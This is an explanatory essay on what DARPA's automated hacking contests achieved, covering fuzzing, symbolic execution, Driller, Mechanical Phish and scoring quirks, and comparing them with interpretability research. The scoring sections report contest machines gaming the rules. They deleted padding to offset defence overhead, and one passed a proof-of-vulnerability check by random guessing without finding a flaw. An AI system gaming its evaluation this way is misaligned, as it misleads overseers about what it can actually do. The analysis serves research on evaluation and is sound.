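# Finding bugs versus explaining programs: what automated hacking competitions achieved, and the parallel with automated interpretability

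## Two kinds of question about a program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, organised the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge. The entrants in both competitions were cyber reasoning systems, which find security flaws in software, prove that they are real and repair them without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended with a final between seven machines in August 2016. The AI Cyber Challenge held its semifinal in 2024 and its final in August 2025. In 2016 the machines received only compiled programs, custom-made for the contest, while in 2025 they received the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count this among the main differences between the two competitions in *SoK*, their study of the later one.

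Both contests awarded points for showing that a particular program failed on a particular input, and for repairs that removed the failure. Neither required a machine to produce a full account of any program. This kind of targeted analysis answers one question about a system, whereas exhaustive analysis aims to account for all of the system's behaviour or all of its parts. Similarly, some researchers who study neural networks investigate one question at a time about a network, while others hope to explain everything inside it. How relevant the contest results are to that hope depends on some facts about programs that were known before either competition.

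### Source code, binaries and flaws

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Java. For a language like C, a compiler translates the text into a binary, the sequence of instructions that a processor carries out, discarding comments and most names. Someone who has only the binary must work out from the instructions which stretches of memory belong together and what each one represents. This work is called reverse engineering.

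A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a user's name and copies the name in without checking its length. A 100-byte name runs past the end of that space and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Often nothing visible happens at first. The program may continue with damaged data or crash an hour later, and a careful attacker may be able to choose the extra 36 bytes so that the program runs the attacker's commands. Because these errors can go unnoticed, testers like to build programs with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks (around each use of memory, for instance) and reports the first bad access.

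An automatic search needs an automatic test of success, which testers call an oracle. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, define a bug oracle as a program that determines whether a given run violates a security policy. Early oracles checked only for crashes. The choice of oracle limits what a search can find. Similarly, Brumley (2018), who headed the winning team of 2016, observes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that a machine looks only for the kinds of vulnerability that people have programmed it to look for. He gives the timing attack as an example of a kind that humans had to invent. In a timing attack, the time a program takes to answer reveals something about a secret. The program doesn't crash, so an oracle that checks only for crashes misses the attack.

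A proof of vulnerability is an input that demonstrably triggers a flaw when the program runs. Large programs rarely have one obvious place to feed in such inputs, so testers write harnesses, small programs that each pass generated bytes to one part of the larger program. In the 2025 final, a proof of vulnerability had to go through one of the harnesses supplied with the project, so a machine could not prove a flaw in code that no harness reached. Zhang and colleagues list 47 harnesses for Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code.

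### What one run can settle

To claim that a program has a flaw is to claim that at least one input makes it fail, or ∃x fail(x), where fail(x) means "the program fails on input x". A single run on such an input proves the claim. Anyone can repeat the run and see the crash without knowing how someone found the input or why the program fails. To claim that the program has no such flaw is to claim that no input makes it fail, or ∀x ¬fail(x). A million runs without a crash don't prove this, because the next input may still make the program fail.

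The best-known statement of this point is from Dijkstra (1970), who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers in a computer at his university. Testing all 2^54 multiplications (about 18 quadrillion), at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The newsletter post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs. A function of a single byte has 256 inputs, so testing each one amounts to a proof. For anything much larger, Dijkstra thought the only solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and use its structure to reason about every input at once.

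A claim about all inputs can still be narrow. For example, a proof that a payroll program never writes outside its own memory covers every input but doesn't show that the program calculates salaries correctly. Proving that no input crashes a program is also targeted analysis, because it answers only one question, though it is much harder than demonstrating a single crash. An exhaustive account would also have to cover everything else the program does.

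No procedure can decide, for every program, whether some input makes it fail. Every tool therefore gives the right answer for some programs and a wrong answer or none for others.

### Searching for one bad input

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. The word dates from 1990, when it referred to a program that produced streams of random characters. Many modern fuzzers add coverage feedback, and the LLVM compiler project's *libFuzzer* is a typical example. It starts with a collection of sample inputs, picks one and alters it at random, perhaps by changing a byte or splicing in a piece of another sample. It then runs the harness on the result, while extra instructions inside the program record which parts of the code ran. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. If the oracle reports a failure,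 the fuzzer saves the input and stops.

LLVM illustrates this with a toy program that crashes only if its input begins with "HI!". Blind guessing would hit those three bytes about once in 16.8 million tries. But the program compares one byte at a time, so an input that begins with "H" reaches new code, and the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. In the sample run, the fuzzer reached new code at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and then triggered the crash.

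If the program compares four bytes with one exact value in a single step, an input with three bytes right gets no further than an input with none right, so the feedback doesn't help. A random guess passes once in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) tries, which takes five days on average at ten thousand tries a second. An eight-byte value would take 58 million years at the same rate.

Compiler techniques can reduce the problem. *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016) describes a way to rewrite such comparisons so that AFL, a popular fuzzer, can work out the value by itself. LibFuzzer can also record how many bits differ between the two compared values and treat a new count as progress. Both techniques require compiling the program from its source code, which the machines of 2016 did not have.

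Symbolic execution goes at the check directly. It runs the program on unknowns instead of values, and then solves for inputs that take a chosen path. For the four-byte check, the condition for getting past is simply that the bytes equal the value, and a constraint solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas) returns the answer at once. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, work through a slightly harder case with two four-byte inputs, a and b. In outline:

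```
x = 1, y = 0
if a ≠ 0:
    y = x + 3
    if b = 0:
        x = 2(a + b)
fail if x − y = 0
```

The program has three paths. If a is zero, x − y is 1 and the program passes, whatever b is. If neither a nor b is zero, x − y is 1 − 4 = −3, and the program also passes. If a is not zero and b is zero, x − y equals 2(a + b) − 4. The solver looks for values that make this expression zero under those two conditions, and it returns a = 2, b = 0. Random testing would have to find such a pair by chance among 2^64 possible pairs.

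The three paths also cover every possible input, so here symbolic execution identifies all the inputs that fail and shows that no others do. If it could always finish its list of paths, it would answer both kinds of question.

### Path explosion

A search of every path through a program usually cannot finish. A program with thirty independent yes/no branches has 2^30 paths, about 1.07 billion, and each further independent branch doubles the number. Two inputs can be enough to take every branch both ways, one going "yes" throughout and the other "no", so a report can show full branch coverage when all but two of the paths are untried. A flaw that needs one particular combination of branches could be on any of the untried paths.

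*The Cyber Grand Challenge* (Musca, 2016), a student paper on the contest, reproduces an example from the founders of the winning team. A loop reads 100 characters and adds one to a counter for each letter b. If the counter ends at exactly 75, the program hits a bug. There are 2^100 paths through the loop, more than 10^30, which is too many for any computer to list. A person who reads the code can see in seconds that any input with exactly 75 b's triggers the bug. The person has replaced the list of paths with a short description of what the loop does. The founders' algorithm does something similar automatically for small portions of the code, by summarising both sides of a branch together.

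Another way to reduce the work is concolic execution, a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic". The engine runs the program on an ordinary input, records the conditions it meets, reverses one of them and uses the solver to find an input that takes the other branch. With a = 1 and b = 1 in the example above, reversing the condition on b gives a = 1 and b = 0, which opens the third path. This makes larger programs manageable, but the engine can miss paths, so finding no bug no longer proves that there is none. Baldoni and colleagues judge that exhaustive symbolic execution is unlikely to scale beyond small applications. Nine years later, *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still describes the available techniques as easing path explosion without entirely solving it.

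For finding flaws, a partial search is often good enough. Microsoft has run symbolic execution around the clock since 2008, and Baldoni and colleagues credit it with nearly 30 per cent of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. Other methods had missed those bugs. Brumley reports that his team's machine in the Cyber Grand Challenge found 67 per cent of its bugs with fuzzing and 33 per cent with symbolic execution. The second figure probably understates symbolic execution's contribution, because it often reached a promising part of the code where the fuzzer then found a bug, which was counted as the fuzzer's. Driller, a rival team's tool, combines the two methods in the same way.

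### Arguments that cover every input

Static analysis means assessing code without executing it (University of Washington, 2014). A static analyser might flag every place where a program copies data without checking its length. Some warnings will be false alarms, because a check elsewhere makes the copy safe. Designers can choose whether the tool errs towards false alarms or missed bugs. If it flags every place that it cannot show to be safe, a clean report rules out that kind of error for all inputs, but programmers get many more false alarms.

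A formal proof uses logic to derive a property of a program from its text. Dijkstra gives a two-line example that starts with numbers r and d, where 0 ≤ r < d. The program halves d, and then, if the new d is no larger than r, subtracts it from r. The claim is that 0 ≤ r < d still holds at the end. After the halving, r is smaller than twice the new d. If r is also smaller than d, the program leaves r unchanged and the claim holds. Otherwise, r is at least d but smaller than 2d, so subtracting d leaves r at least zero and smaller than d. The proof covers infinitely many inputs with these two cases and doesn't require running the program.

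Proving a program correct is laborious. When Dijkstra did it for a simple search loop that any programmer would accept at sight, he admitted that the "pomp and length" of the proof infuriated him. As Musca notes, a proof is also only as good as the match between the logical rules and what the program really does. Donald Knuth once warned readers of some code that he had only proved it correct, not tried it. Engineers have nonetheless completed proofs for entire programs, including the operating-system kernel seL4.

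### Neural networks as binaries

A training procedure adjusts a neural network's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out how the network works.

Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program. The network's parameters correspond to the binary, and its architecture to the processor that runs it. The activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on a given input, correspond to the contents of memory. A neuron, or a direction among many neurons, corresponds to a variable. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines the field by the same analogy.

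Olah also argues that the project might succeed. The space of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs. The same is true of ordinary software, but people can understand software by reading its code. The code describes the behaviour far more briefly than a list of inputs would, as the loop with 75 b's shows. Olah reasons that a network's parameters are also a finite description, if people can learn to read them. He expects this to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, but adds that people often come to understand binaries as large as an operating system.

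Reverse engineers may not recognise that last picture. In December 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, published *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, his notes of a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona. Nanda had assumed that the goal was to turn the whole binary back into source code. Yona thought this was a massive waste of time, and that the skill lies in finding the small part that matters. To locate the code in Photoshop that checks a serial number, a reverse engineer can enter a wrong number, halt the program when it opens the error window, and look at which functions led there, without understanding the rest of Photoshop. Olah and Yona need not contradict each other, since many people with separate questions may together come to understand most of an operating system. But Yona describes targeted analysis, while the ambition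 Olah takes from the analogy is closer to exhaustive analysis. "Reverse engineering" covers both, and the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page also uses the term for what the machines did in 2016.

Olah and Yona both acknowledge weak points in the analogy. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah notes that a network never had source code to recover, because training goes straight from an objective to parameters. Yona pointed out that ordinary programs represent their inputs in standard, familiar ways, whereas finding the representations inside a network is a large part of the work. The field has also not settled what its basic unit is. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the notion of a "feature" central yet elusive.

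Some researchers have tried the tools themselves on neural networks, with uneven results. *TensorFuzz* (2018) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing and found numerical errors, disagreements between networks and their compressed versions, and unwanted outputs from small language models. Symbolic execution was less successful. According to *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), networks typically have no branches to follow, their arithmetic is highly non-linear, and thousands of neurons were far beyond the solvers of the time. To get around these obstacles, the paper considers only networks built from rectified linear units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit then behaves like a yes/no branch, which brings back path explosion, since thirty units allow up to 2^30 combinations.

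Nobody appears to have compared either DARPA competition with interpretability research before, so this comparison builds only on the general analogy of Olah and Nanda. It has to allow for one large difference. Everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, and a machine can detect one, but no comparable automatic test exists for much of what people want to know about a network, such as whether it would deceive its users.

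## The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2014 to 2016: what was scored and what was found

DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013 and had spent $55 million on it by the eve of the final, according to Pellerin (2016). The contest was a form of capture the flag, a game in which teams of hackers receive the same unfamiliar programs, look for flaws in them, repair their own copies and attack everyone else's. In DARPA's version, machines replaced both the players and the judges. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers designed the scoring. There were too many submissions to mark by hand, so a machine could earn points only for what a referee program could measure.

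MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* contains 250 programs that teams wrote for the contest. Each is a network service in C or C++, for tasks such as transferring files, and has at least one planted memory error that someone can trigger over the network. The teams also supplied an input that demonstrates each planted flaw, and thousands of tests to check whether the service still works. DARPA asked for a range of difficulty from "challenging to beyond state-of-the-art", so it presumably expected the machines to fail on some programs.

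The services ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. Programs make requests to an operating system through system calls. DECREE has no files and only seven system calls, which end the program, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory and supply random numbers. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Mechanical Phish* that having so few helped because developers of a symbolic execution engine have to model each system call, and Linux has more than 300. Their team, Shellphish, finished third in the final. Many of its members thought DECREE's simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible, according to Team Shellphish (2017) in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*.

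### The qualifying event

On 3 June 2015, 28 of the 104 registered teams ran their systems on 131 programs for 24 hours. By comparison, most human contests involve about ten programs over 48 hours (DARPA, 2015). Fifteen of the systems failed catastrophically as soon as the event began, according to The Verge's *DARPA’s quest for automated bug-hunters is heating up*.

For each program, a machine could submit a replacement binary, in which it had tried to remove the flaws, and a proof of vulnerability, which at this stage only had to crash the original. The score for that program was a product:

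```
score = availability × security × evaluation
```

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1. The organisers included it because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. It was the lower of two scores, one for how many of the authors' tests the replacement still passed and one for how much extra memory, processor time and file size it used. The first 10 per cent of overhead carried no penalty, and an overhead of 100 per cent brought the score to zero.

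A replacement scored 0 for security unless it stopped at least one of the authors' own proofs. If it did, it scored between 1 and 2, with half of the second point for resisting the authors' proofs and half for resisting every proof that the other machines had submitted. The authors' proofs had to count because anyone could enter, so a team could have registered many fake competitors whose attacks it already knew how to block.

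The Evaluation score was 2 if the machine produced a working proof of vulnerability and 1 if it did not. A perfect performance therefore scored 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, and a perfect repair without a proof scored 2. A machine that returned the program unchanged scored 0, even if it had proved that the program had a flaw.

The organisers knew of 590 flaws in the 131 programs, about 4.5 each, and the best repairs from all the competitors together fixed every one. Pellerin reports that Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, said no single machine came close to this. Walker also said that the machines had proved at least one flaw in 73 per cent of the programs, or about 96. LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) gives the number as "more than 99".

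On either figure, the machines repaired every known flaw in about thirty programs in which they had not proved any flaw. Trail of Bits, a security company and one of the 28 entrants, reported in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its system found flaws in 65 programs but successfully patched 94. The system put a check before every memory access that it couldn't show to be safe, and made the program shut down if a check failed. This method didn't require knowing where the flaw was. The company had also built a method that repaired only the places where its system had found a bug, and the resulting programs ran slightly faster. It chose the generic method because that also fixed bugs the system couldn't find.

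So the figure of 590 flaws counts repairs, and the machines may have made many of them without identifying the flaw.

Trail of Bits ranked second for bugs found but ninth overall, and only seven teams qualified. Of its 94 patched programs, 56 worked fully, 30 worked in part and 8 didn't work, but the bigger problem was how slowly the patched programs ran. DARPA kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could optimise for them, and Trail of Bits had to make its own. With these, it found that even its slowest patching method typically added 33 per cent to processor time, while the official figure was 76 per cent. The company calculated that its system had scored 106 points and come second, but the official score was 21.36. Shellphish crashed only 42 programs and prevented crashes in 49, but its patched programs ran faster and it qualified.

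### The rules of the final

In the final, on 4 August 2016, seven machines competed over 82 challenge sets, each a service made of one or more flawed binaries. The game lasted a little over nine hours and had 96 rounds, with 10 to 15 challenge sets in play at a time. An air gap separated the machines from their teams. Every machine defended its own copy of each service and could attack its six rivals' copies.

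A crash alone was no longer enough to prove a flaw. The referee accepted two kinds of proof, each modeled on a real attack. The first represented taking control of a program. A machine had to make a rival's program crash with two processor registers set to values the referee had just chosen, and one of them had to be the register that holds the address of the next instruction. The second represented data theft, and required the machine to read four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data in the program's memory.

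The score for each challenge set in each round was again availability × security × evaluation, but the organisers had redefined the terms. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service during the round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of rivals that the machine's proof had worked against. A service could use only 5 per cent more memory or running time without lowering its availability score.

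Suppose a machine has replaced a binary and the replacement is slightly too slow, so availability is 0.95. No rival breaks into it in this round, so security is 2. The machine's own proof works against two of its six rivals, so evaluation is 1 + 2/6, or 1.33. The score is 0.95 × 2 × 1.33, or about 2.53, which the scoreboard showed as 253. A machine that kept the original binary and attacked no rivals would have scored 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if one did. Without its two successful attacks, the first machine would have scored 1.9, less than an idle machine that no rival broke into.

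Replacing a binary also took the service offline for a round, in which it scored nothing, and let rivals download and study the replacement. If a rival was breaking into the original in every round, a machine that installed a perfect replacement lost 1 point for the round offline and then gained 1 point in each later round. If no rival ever broke into the original, the machine lost 2 points and gained nothing.

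### Why the authors' proofs no longer counted

The qualifying event used the authors' proofs as a fixed standard, but the final did not have one. Price and colleagues say this was because they expected the machines to keep replacing their binaries in response to attacks, and a proof written for the original was unlikely to work on the replacements. Such a proof can depend on where things are in memory, so even a clumsy patch may break it while leaving the flaw in place.

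Both events also faced a more basic difficulty. Price and colleagues write that the world would be saner "if an analytic technique existed" that could examine an application and list all its exploitable vulnerabilities. Because none did, they judged a program's security only by the attacks that people or machines had actually tried against it. In the final, all the attacks came from rivals, so the referee gave an unpatched original program full marks for security in any round in which no rival broke into it, although the organisers knew that every original contained a flaw.

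The blogger fuzzyll (2016), who analysed the raw scores of the final, defended this design. DARPA already had generic defences and wanted machines that repair the particular flaw. Without the authors' proofs, a machine needed both a patch and a proof to score consistently, and in fuzzyll's view producing both demonstrates "true understanding" of the vulnerability.

The organisers hoped that penalising overhead would push teams towards targeted repairs, but the programs were so small that almost any change seemed to add a lot of overhead. They therefore padded each binary with a useless PDF file and a computation over its contents. Teams worked out that they could delete both, and used the resources this freed for generic defences. One machine also submitted random guesses at the secret bytes whenever it had no working attack. One guess was right and passed the test for a proof of vulnerability,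 though the machine had not identified any flaw. Price and colleagues concluded that using the challenge authors' proofs in the final as well might have given teams more reason to defend their programs and shown their patching abilities better.

### Twenty of 82 challenge sets

By the end of the final, the seven machines had proved only 20 of the 82 challenge sets vulnerable, or 24 per cent. Team Shellphish counted how many each machine had proved:

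| System | Team | Points | Challenge sets proved vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 |
| Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 | 6 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | 6 |

Points were not closely related to the number of proofs. Xandra came second with four proofs because it was the best of the seven systems at preventing attacks and second best at keeping its services running (Nguyen-Tuong, 2018, *Xandra*).

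The machines may still have found flaws in the other 62 sets. A machine could find a crash but fail to turn it into one of the two accepted proofs. Mechanical Phish found crashes that it judged exploitable in more than 40 binaries but produced only 15 exploits, partly because of bugs in its own code. A machine could also find a flaw and only repair its own copy, or send a working proof after every rival had patched. According to fuzzyll's data, the average challenge set was in play for about 17 rounds, or 100 minutes, whereas in the qualifying event the machines had 24 hours and needed only a crash. This difference is one reason not to read the drop from 73 to 24 per cent as a decline in ability.

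Twenty is therefore a minimum for the number of sets in which the machines found something, and nobody has published the true number. It is an even weaker guide to how many flaws there were. All 82 sets contained at least one, and Communications of the ACM reports that the machines also found, and defended against, vulnerabilities that the designers hadn't deliberately included. Nobody could tell a sound program from one whose flaw had gone unproved by looking only at the record of attacks. The organisers could tell only because the programs' authors had planted the flaws.

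Analysis without a proof could also make a program look exploitable when it was not. One team added a fake flaw to most of its replacement binaries, an overflow that was easy to find and looked easy to exploit. One processor instruction gave a different result on the contest hardware than in the usual analysis tools, so the program never reached the overflow during the contest. Several rivals tried to exploit it and failed. Price and colleagues found no case in which a machine exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced.

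Some of the 20 proofs were impressive. One machine proved a customised version of the "crackaddr" bug, a flaw in how the mail program Sendmail handled addresses. Researchers had recreated the bug and published papers on why automatic tools couldn't find it. A commentator at the event called the bug "the Everest of program analysis", and Walker said proving it was "a huge thing".

### How an idle machine would have done

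Many rounds passed without a successful attack, and both fuzzyll and Team Shellphish wondered how a machine that never attacked or patched would have done.

In fuzzyll's calculation, the idle machine receives 100 points for a challenge set in any round in which some proof worked against some competitor, and 200 points otherwise, for a total of 258,500. Team Shellphish made the harsher assumption that once a proof had worked against anyone, it would work against the idle machine for as long as the challenge set stayed in play, which gave a total of 255,678. Either total would have beaten Mechanical Phish to third place and the $750,000 prize.

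The final had 1,422 chances to break into a program, counting each challenge set once for every round it was in play. The total of 258,500 implies that a proof succeeded in 259 of them, or 18 per cent. In the rest, a flawed program left untouched earned full marks for security. If all seven machines had done nothing, each would have scored 284,400, more than the actual winner did.

Neither calculation includes the extra points the other machines would have earned by attacking an undefended rival. fuzzyll couldn't audit the official scores, and noted that some proofs may have failed only because every real competitor had patched, and would have worked against the idle machine. Team Shellphish suggested that machines might also have not launched some attacks for the same reason, but thought this unlikely to matter much, because Mayhem had patched only ten binaries and could still be attacked.

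The margins are also small compared with the measurement noise. All the machines should have had the same availability in the first round of each challenge set, before anyone could have patched, but their averages differed by up to 1.6 percentage points, and Mechanical Phish had the lowest. Over a whole game, a difference that size is worth about 4,000 points. The idle machine beats Mechanical Phish by 4,048 points in one calculation and by 1,226 in the other, so the idle machine's third place is uncertain. It is much more certain that it would have finished near the middle of the field or better, unless the machines held back a great many working attacks.

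Walker nevertheless considered the main goal achieved. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), he called the final a "clear proof of principle" that cyber defence at machine speed is possible. On fuzzyll's figures, five of the seven machines would have scored more by doing nothing. fuzzyll blamed this on the difficulty of the problem and the incompleteness of the systems rather than on the rules, and thought it obvious how far the machines still had to go. This is compatible with Walker's judgement, because the machines did find and repair flaws in programs they had never seen, within hours and without help.

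### Mayhem against machines and people

The winner, Mayhem, broke down partway through. According to fuzzyll, it was taking too long to receive data and did nothing for about the last thirty rounds. Team Shellphish puts the trouble earlier, since Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49. Its services kept running throughout, so in the second half of the game it was close to an idle machine.

The round-by-round scores that fuzzyll published show how little this affected Mayhem's score. Mayhem was 11,701 points ahead of the imaginary idle machine after the first 30 rounds, and 11,542 points ahead at the end, 66 rounds later. It earned its whole lead in the first third of the game, when its attacks were landing, and afterwards scored about as many points as the idle machine. It also patched sparingly. Brumley, whose company built Mayhem, explains that if a patch added more than 5 per cent of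 overhead, it could be better to keep running the original, flawed binary.

The prize included an invitation to DEF CON's capture the flag contest, which began the next day and had previously been open only to human teams. DARPA (2016) quoted Walker's prediction that any finish for the machine "save last place would be shocking". Mayhem came last of 15, with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winners, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning from Carnegie Mellon University, had 113,555. LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the contest, noted that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Brumley, who was also the winning team's faculty mentor, says Mayhem was beating some human teams on two of the three days.

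Brumley saw people and Mayhem work on the same programs. His human team once suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Reaching the flaw meant tracking a combination of branches and program state too complicated for a person to follow, and Mayhem produced a working exploit in a fraction of a second. The people were better at abstracting from details and sensing which part of a program deserved attention. Brumley thought the two worked best together, with a person's intuition about where to look guiding the machine's brute force.

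## Mechanical Phish: proving and blocking flaws without understanding the program

Mechanical Phish is the best documented of the seven finalists. Shellphish, a team from a university security lab, released the whole system as open source, and at the start of 2017 it was the only team to have done so. It also published a list of its own mistakes. The system found, proved and blocked flaws without explaining what a program was for.

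### How Driller searches

Driller, the part of Mechanical Phish that looked for crashes, combines the fuzzer AFL with a symbolic execution engine. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a distinction between general input, for which a program accepts many values (such as a user's name), and specific input, for which it accepts very few (such as a password).

Checks on specific input divide a program into compartments. A fuzzer explores the inside of a compartment quickly but rarely gets into the next one. Driller therefore saves symbolic execution, which is slow, for the checks in between, and works in a cycle:

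1. AFL fuzzes with coverage feedback. It keeps each input that causes a new transition, a step from one basic block (a run of instructions with no branch inside it) to another that no earlier input had caused. It also keeps inputs that go round a loop a markedly different number of times.
2. If AFL makes a certain number of alterations without finding a new transition, Driller treats it as stuck and hands the inputs that AFL kept to the symbolic execution engine.
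3. The engine uses concolic execution to retrace each input, so it follows one path at a time. It reverses a branch only if going the other way would be a transition that AFL has never seen, and asks the constraint solver for an input that does so.
4. AFL adds the solver's inputs to its collection and starts altering those.

This avoids path explosion because Driller tries to cover each transition once instead of every path. A program with thirty independent yes/no branches has about a billion paths, but only 60 transitions out of those branches.

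### One program from start to crash

Stephens and colleagues follow Driller through a program from the qualifying event called NRFIN_00017. A client sends it the design of an electrical circuit, and the program builds a model of the circuit and tests it. AFL reached 58 basic blocks of start-up code and then got stuck almost immediately, at a check that works like this:

```
read a 32-bit number, mode
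if mode = 13980:   build the model
if mode = 809110:  examine the model
otherwise:         report an error
```

A random guess has about one chance in two billion of hitting either number. The solver found both, and AFL resumed but soon got stuck at another check of the same sort. After a second call to the solver, AFL found 271 more basic blocks in the code that reads the circuit design. This code accepts general input, so AFL could explore it without the solver until AFL ran out of new transitions.

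After the third call to the solver, the search reached another 74 blocks, which add particular components to the circuit. For one component, a circuit breaker, the program accepts only ratings of 15 or 20 amps. The solver supplied the right values, AFL altered the resulting inputs, and one altered input crashed the program because the programmers had left out a check. The whole search took about two and a quarter hours. Fuzzing alone did not get past the early checks in 24 hours, and symbolic execution alone ran into path explosion almost immediately.

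The numbers 15 and 20 stood for current ratings in the program. The solver only had to find two numbers that satisfied a comparison, and Driller reached the flaw without any representation of circuits or breakers.

### What Driller misses

Stephens and colleagues ran Driller for up to 24 hours on each of 126 programs from the qualifying event. Fuzzing alone crashed 68 of them and symbolic execution alone crashed 16. Driller crashed 77, as many as the top-scoring team did in the event, although Stephens and colleagues note that they had more time to prepare and refine their methods.

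Every program contained at least one planted vulnerability, but Driller found no crash in 49 of them. In 17 of these, AFL kept finding new transitions until time ran out but never hit a crash. In the other 32, AFL got stuck, and in 28 of those the solver could not produce any input that reached a new transition. Each run stopped at the first crash, so the 77 successes don't show how many other flaws those programs contained.

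The solver produced only 101 inputs across the 13 programs where it helped, but they led to most of the transitions that Driller reached in those programs. AFL's first attempt accounted for 28 per cent of these transitions, the solver for 15 per cent, and AFL's further work on the solver's inputs for the remaining 57 per cent. These percentages exclude code that Driller never reached. Stephens and colleagues did not measure how much there was, because mapping each program completely would have needed a much heavier analysis.

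To stay practical, Driller solves only for inputs that trigger transitions AFL has not yet recorded, which makes it miss some flaws. Suppose a program uses the same comparison routine to check the user's command against three command words, and the third command contains a flaw. Once AFL has recorded the routine both matching a letter and failing to match one, neither outcome counts as new, even when the routine is checking a different word, so Driller may never solve for the third command. Driller also explores a little way beyond each new transition, which sometimes helps, but Stephens and colleagues call this an imperfect solution. For the same reason, Driller can miss a flaw that needs an unusual combination of familiar steps.

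Programs that treat the same input as general in one place and specific in another cause another difficulty. For example, a program might accept any command that comes with a matching checksum, and examine the letters of the command only later. After nearly any change AFL makes, the checksum no longer matches, so the program rejects the input before it reaches the later code. The solver then has to explore that code without AFL's help, and path explosion returns.

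Driller also looks only for crashes, and a program can leak secret data without crashing. For the final, Team Shellphish added a component that traced how secret data flowed into a program's output. Tracing every input was too slow, so the component examined only those that AFL had kept as interesting. The team acknowledges that this missed some leaks.

### From a crash to a proof

In the final, a proof had to show control over certain processor registers or reveal secret data; a crash alone was not enough. Mechanical Phish retraced the crashing input with its symbolic execution engine to get formulas for how registers and memory at the crash depended on the input. For each method on a ready-made list, a solver then looked for an input that the referee would accept as proof. A faster component handled simple cases by trial and error.

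Team Shellphish writes that the machine "does not need to understand the root cause of the bug". Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain that different programming errors can lead to the same type of crash, and the machine had methods for a few types of crash rather than for types of error. It worked forward from the state in which the program failed, whereas a programmer correcting the error has to work back from that state to the mistake that caused it.

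Mechanical Phish proved more challenge sets vulnerable than any other finalist and patched nearly all of them, but it didn't need to diagnose a flaw to prove it, and its patches didn't use a diagnosis. This weakens fuzzyll's argument that a machine that produces both a proof and a patch has shown "true understanding" of a vulnerability.

### Hardening instead of repair

A targeted repair corrects a particular flaw, for instance by adding a missing length check. Generic hardening makes a whole class of flaws harder to exploit, wherever they occur. Mechanical Phish relied on hardening in the final. The team had also planned targeted repairs, but lacked the people to finish them and worried about replacing the same binary too often.

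One of its measures protected return addresses. When a program calls a function, it stores the address of the instruction to return to, and an overflow can overwrite that address. Mechanical Phish rewrote programs to scramble each stored address with a random number and unscramble it before use. An attacker who overwrites the address without knowing the number sends the program to a meaningless location, where it will probably crash. The overflow remains, and an overlong input can still crash the service. This protection was enough for the competition because a crash of this kind earned a rival no points.

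To save time, the machine left some functions without this protection, including any that more than five other functions called. The team assumed that these widely used functions were unlikely to contain bugs and that protecting them would usually add too much overhead.

Shellphish used a targeted method in the qualifying event, where any crash counted against a program. Its tool took a crash the machine had found, located the instruction where the program failed, and inserted a check that made the program exit quietly if that instruction was about to cause a crash. This prevented the crash without fixing the mistake that led to it. At least one other team that qualified replaced the crashing instruction with an exit.

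The performance penalties did not deter generic hardening, as Price and colleagues had hoped they would, because teams could offset the overhead of their defences by deleting the PDF padding from each binary. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had guessed that the PDF was there to test whether their tools could remove it safely, since a few programs also used its contents for other purposes.

The organisers had compiled most of the programs without the usual optimisations, which left more room to improve their performance. Mechanical Phish applied some of these optimisations, such as deleting assignments that had no effect, and Team Shellphish reports that its patches often did not reduce overall performance. Many replacement binaries in the final used fewer resources than the originals. Price and colleagues concluded that performance limits alone cannot force targeted repairs on small programs.

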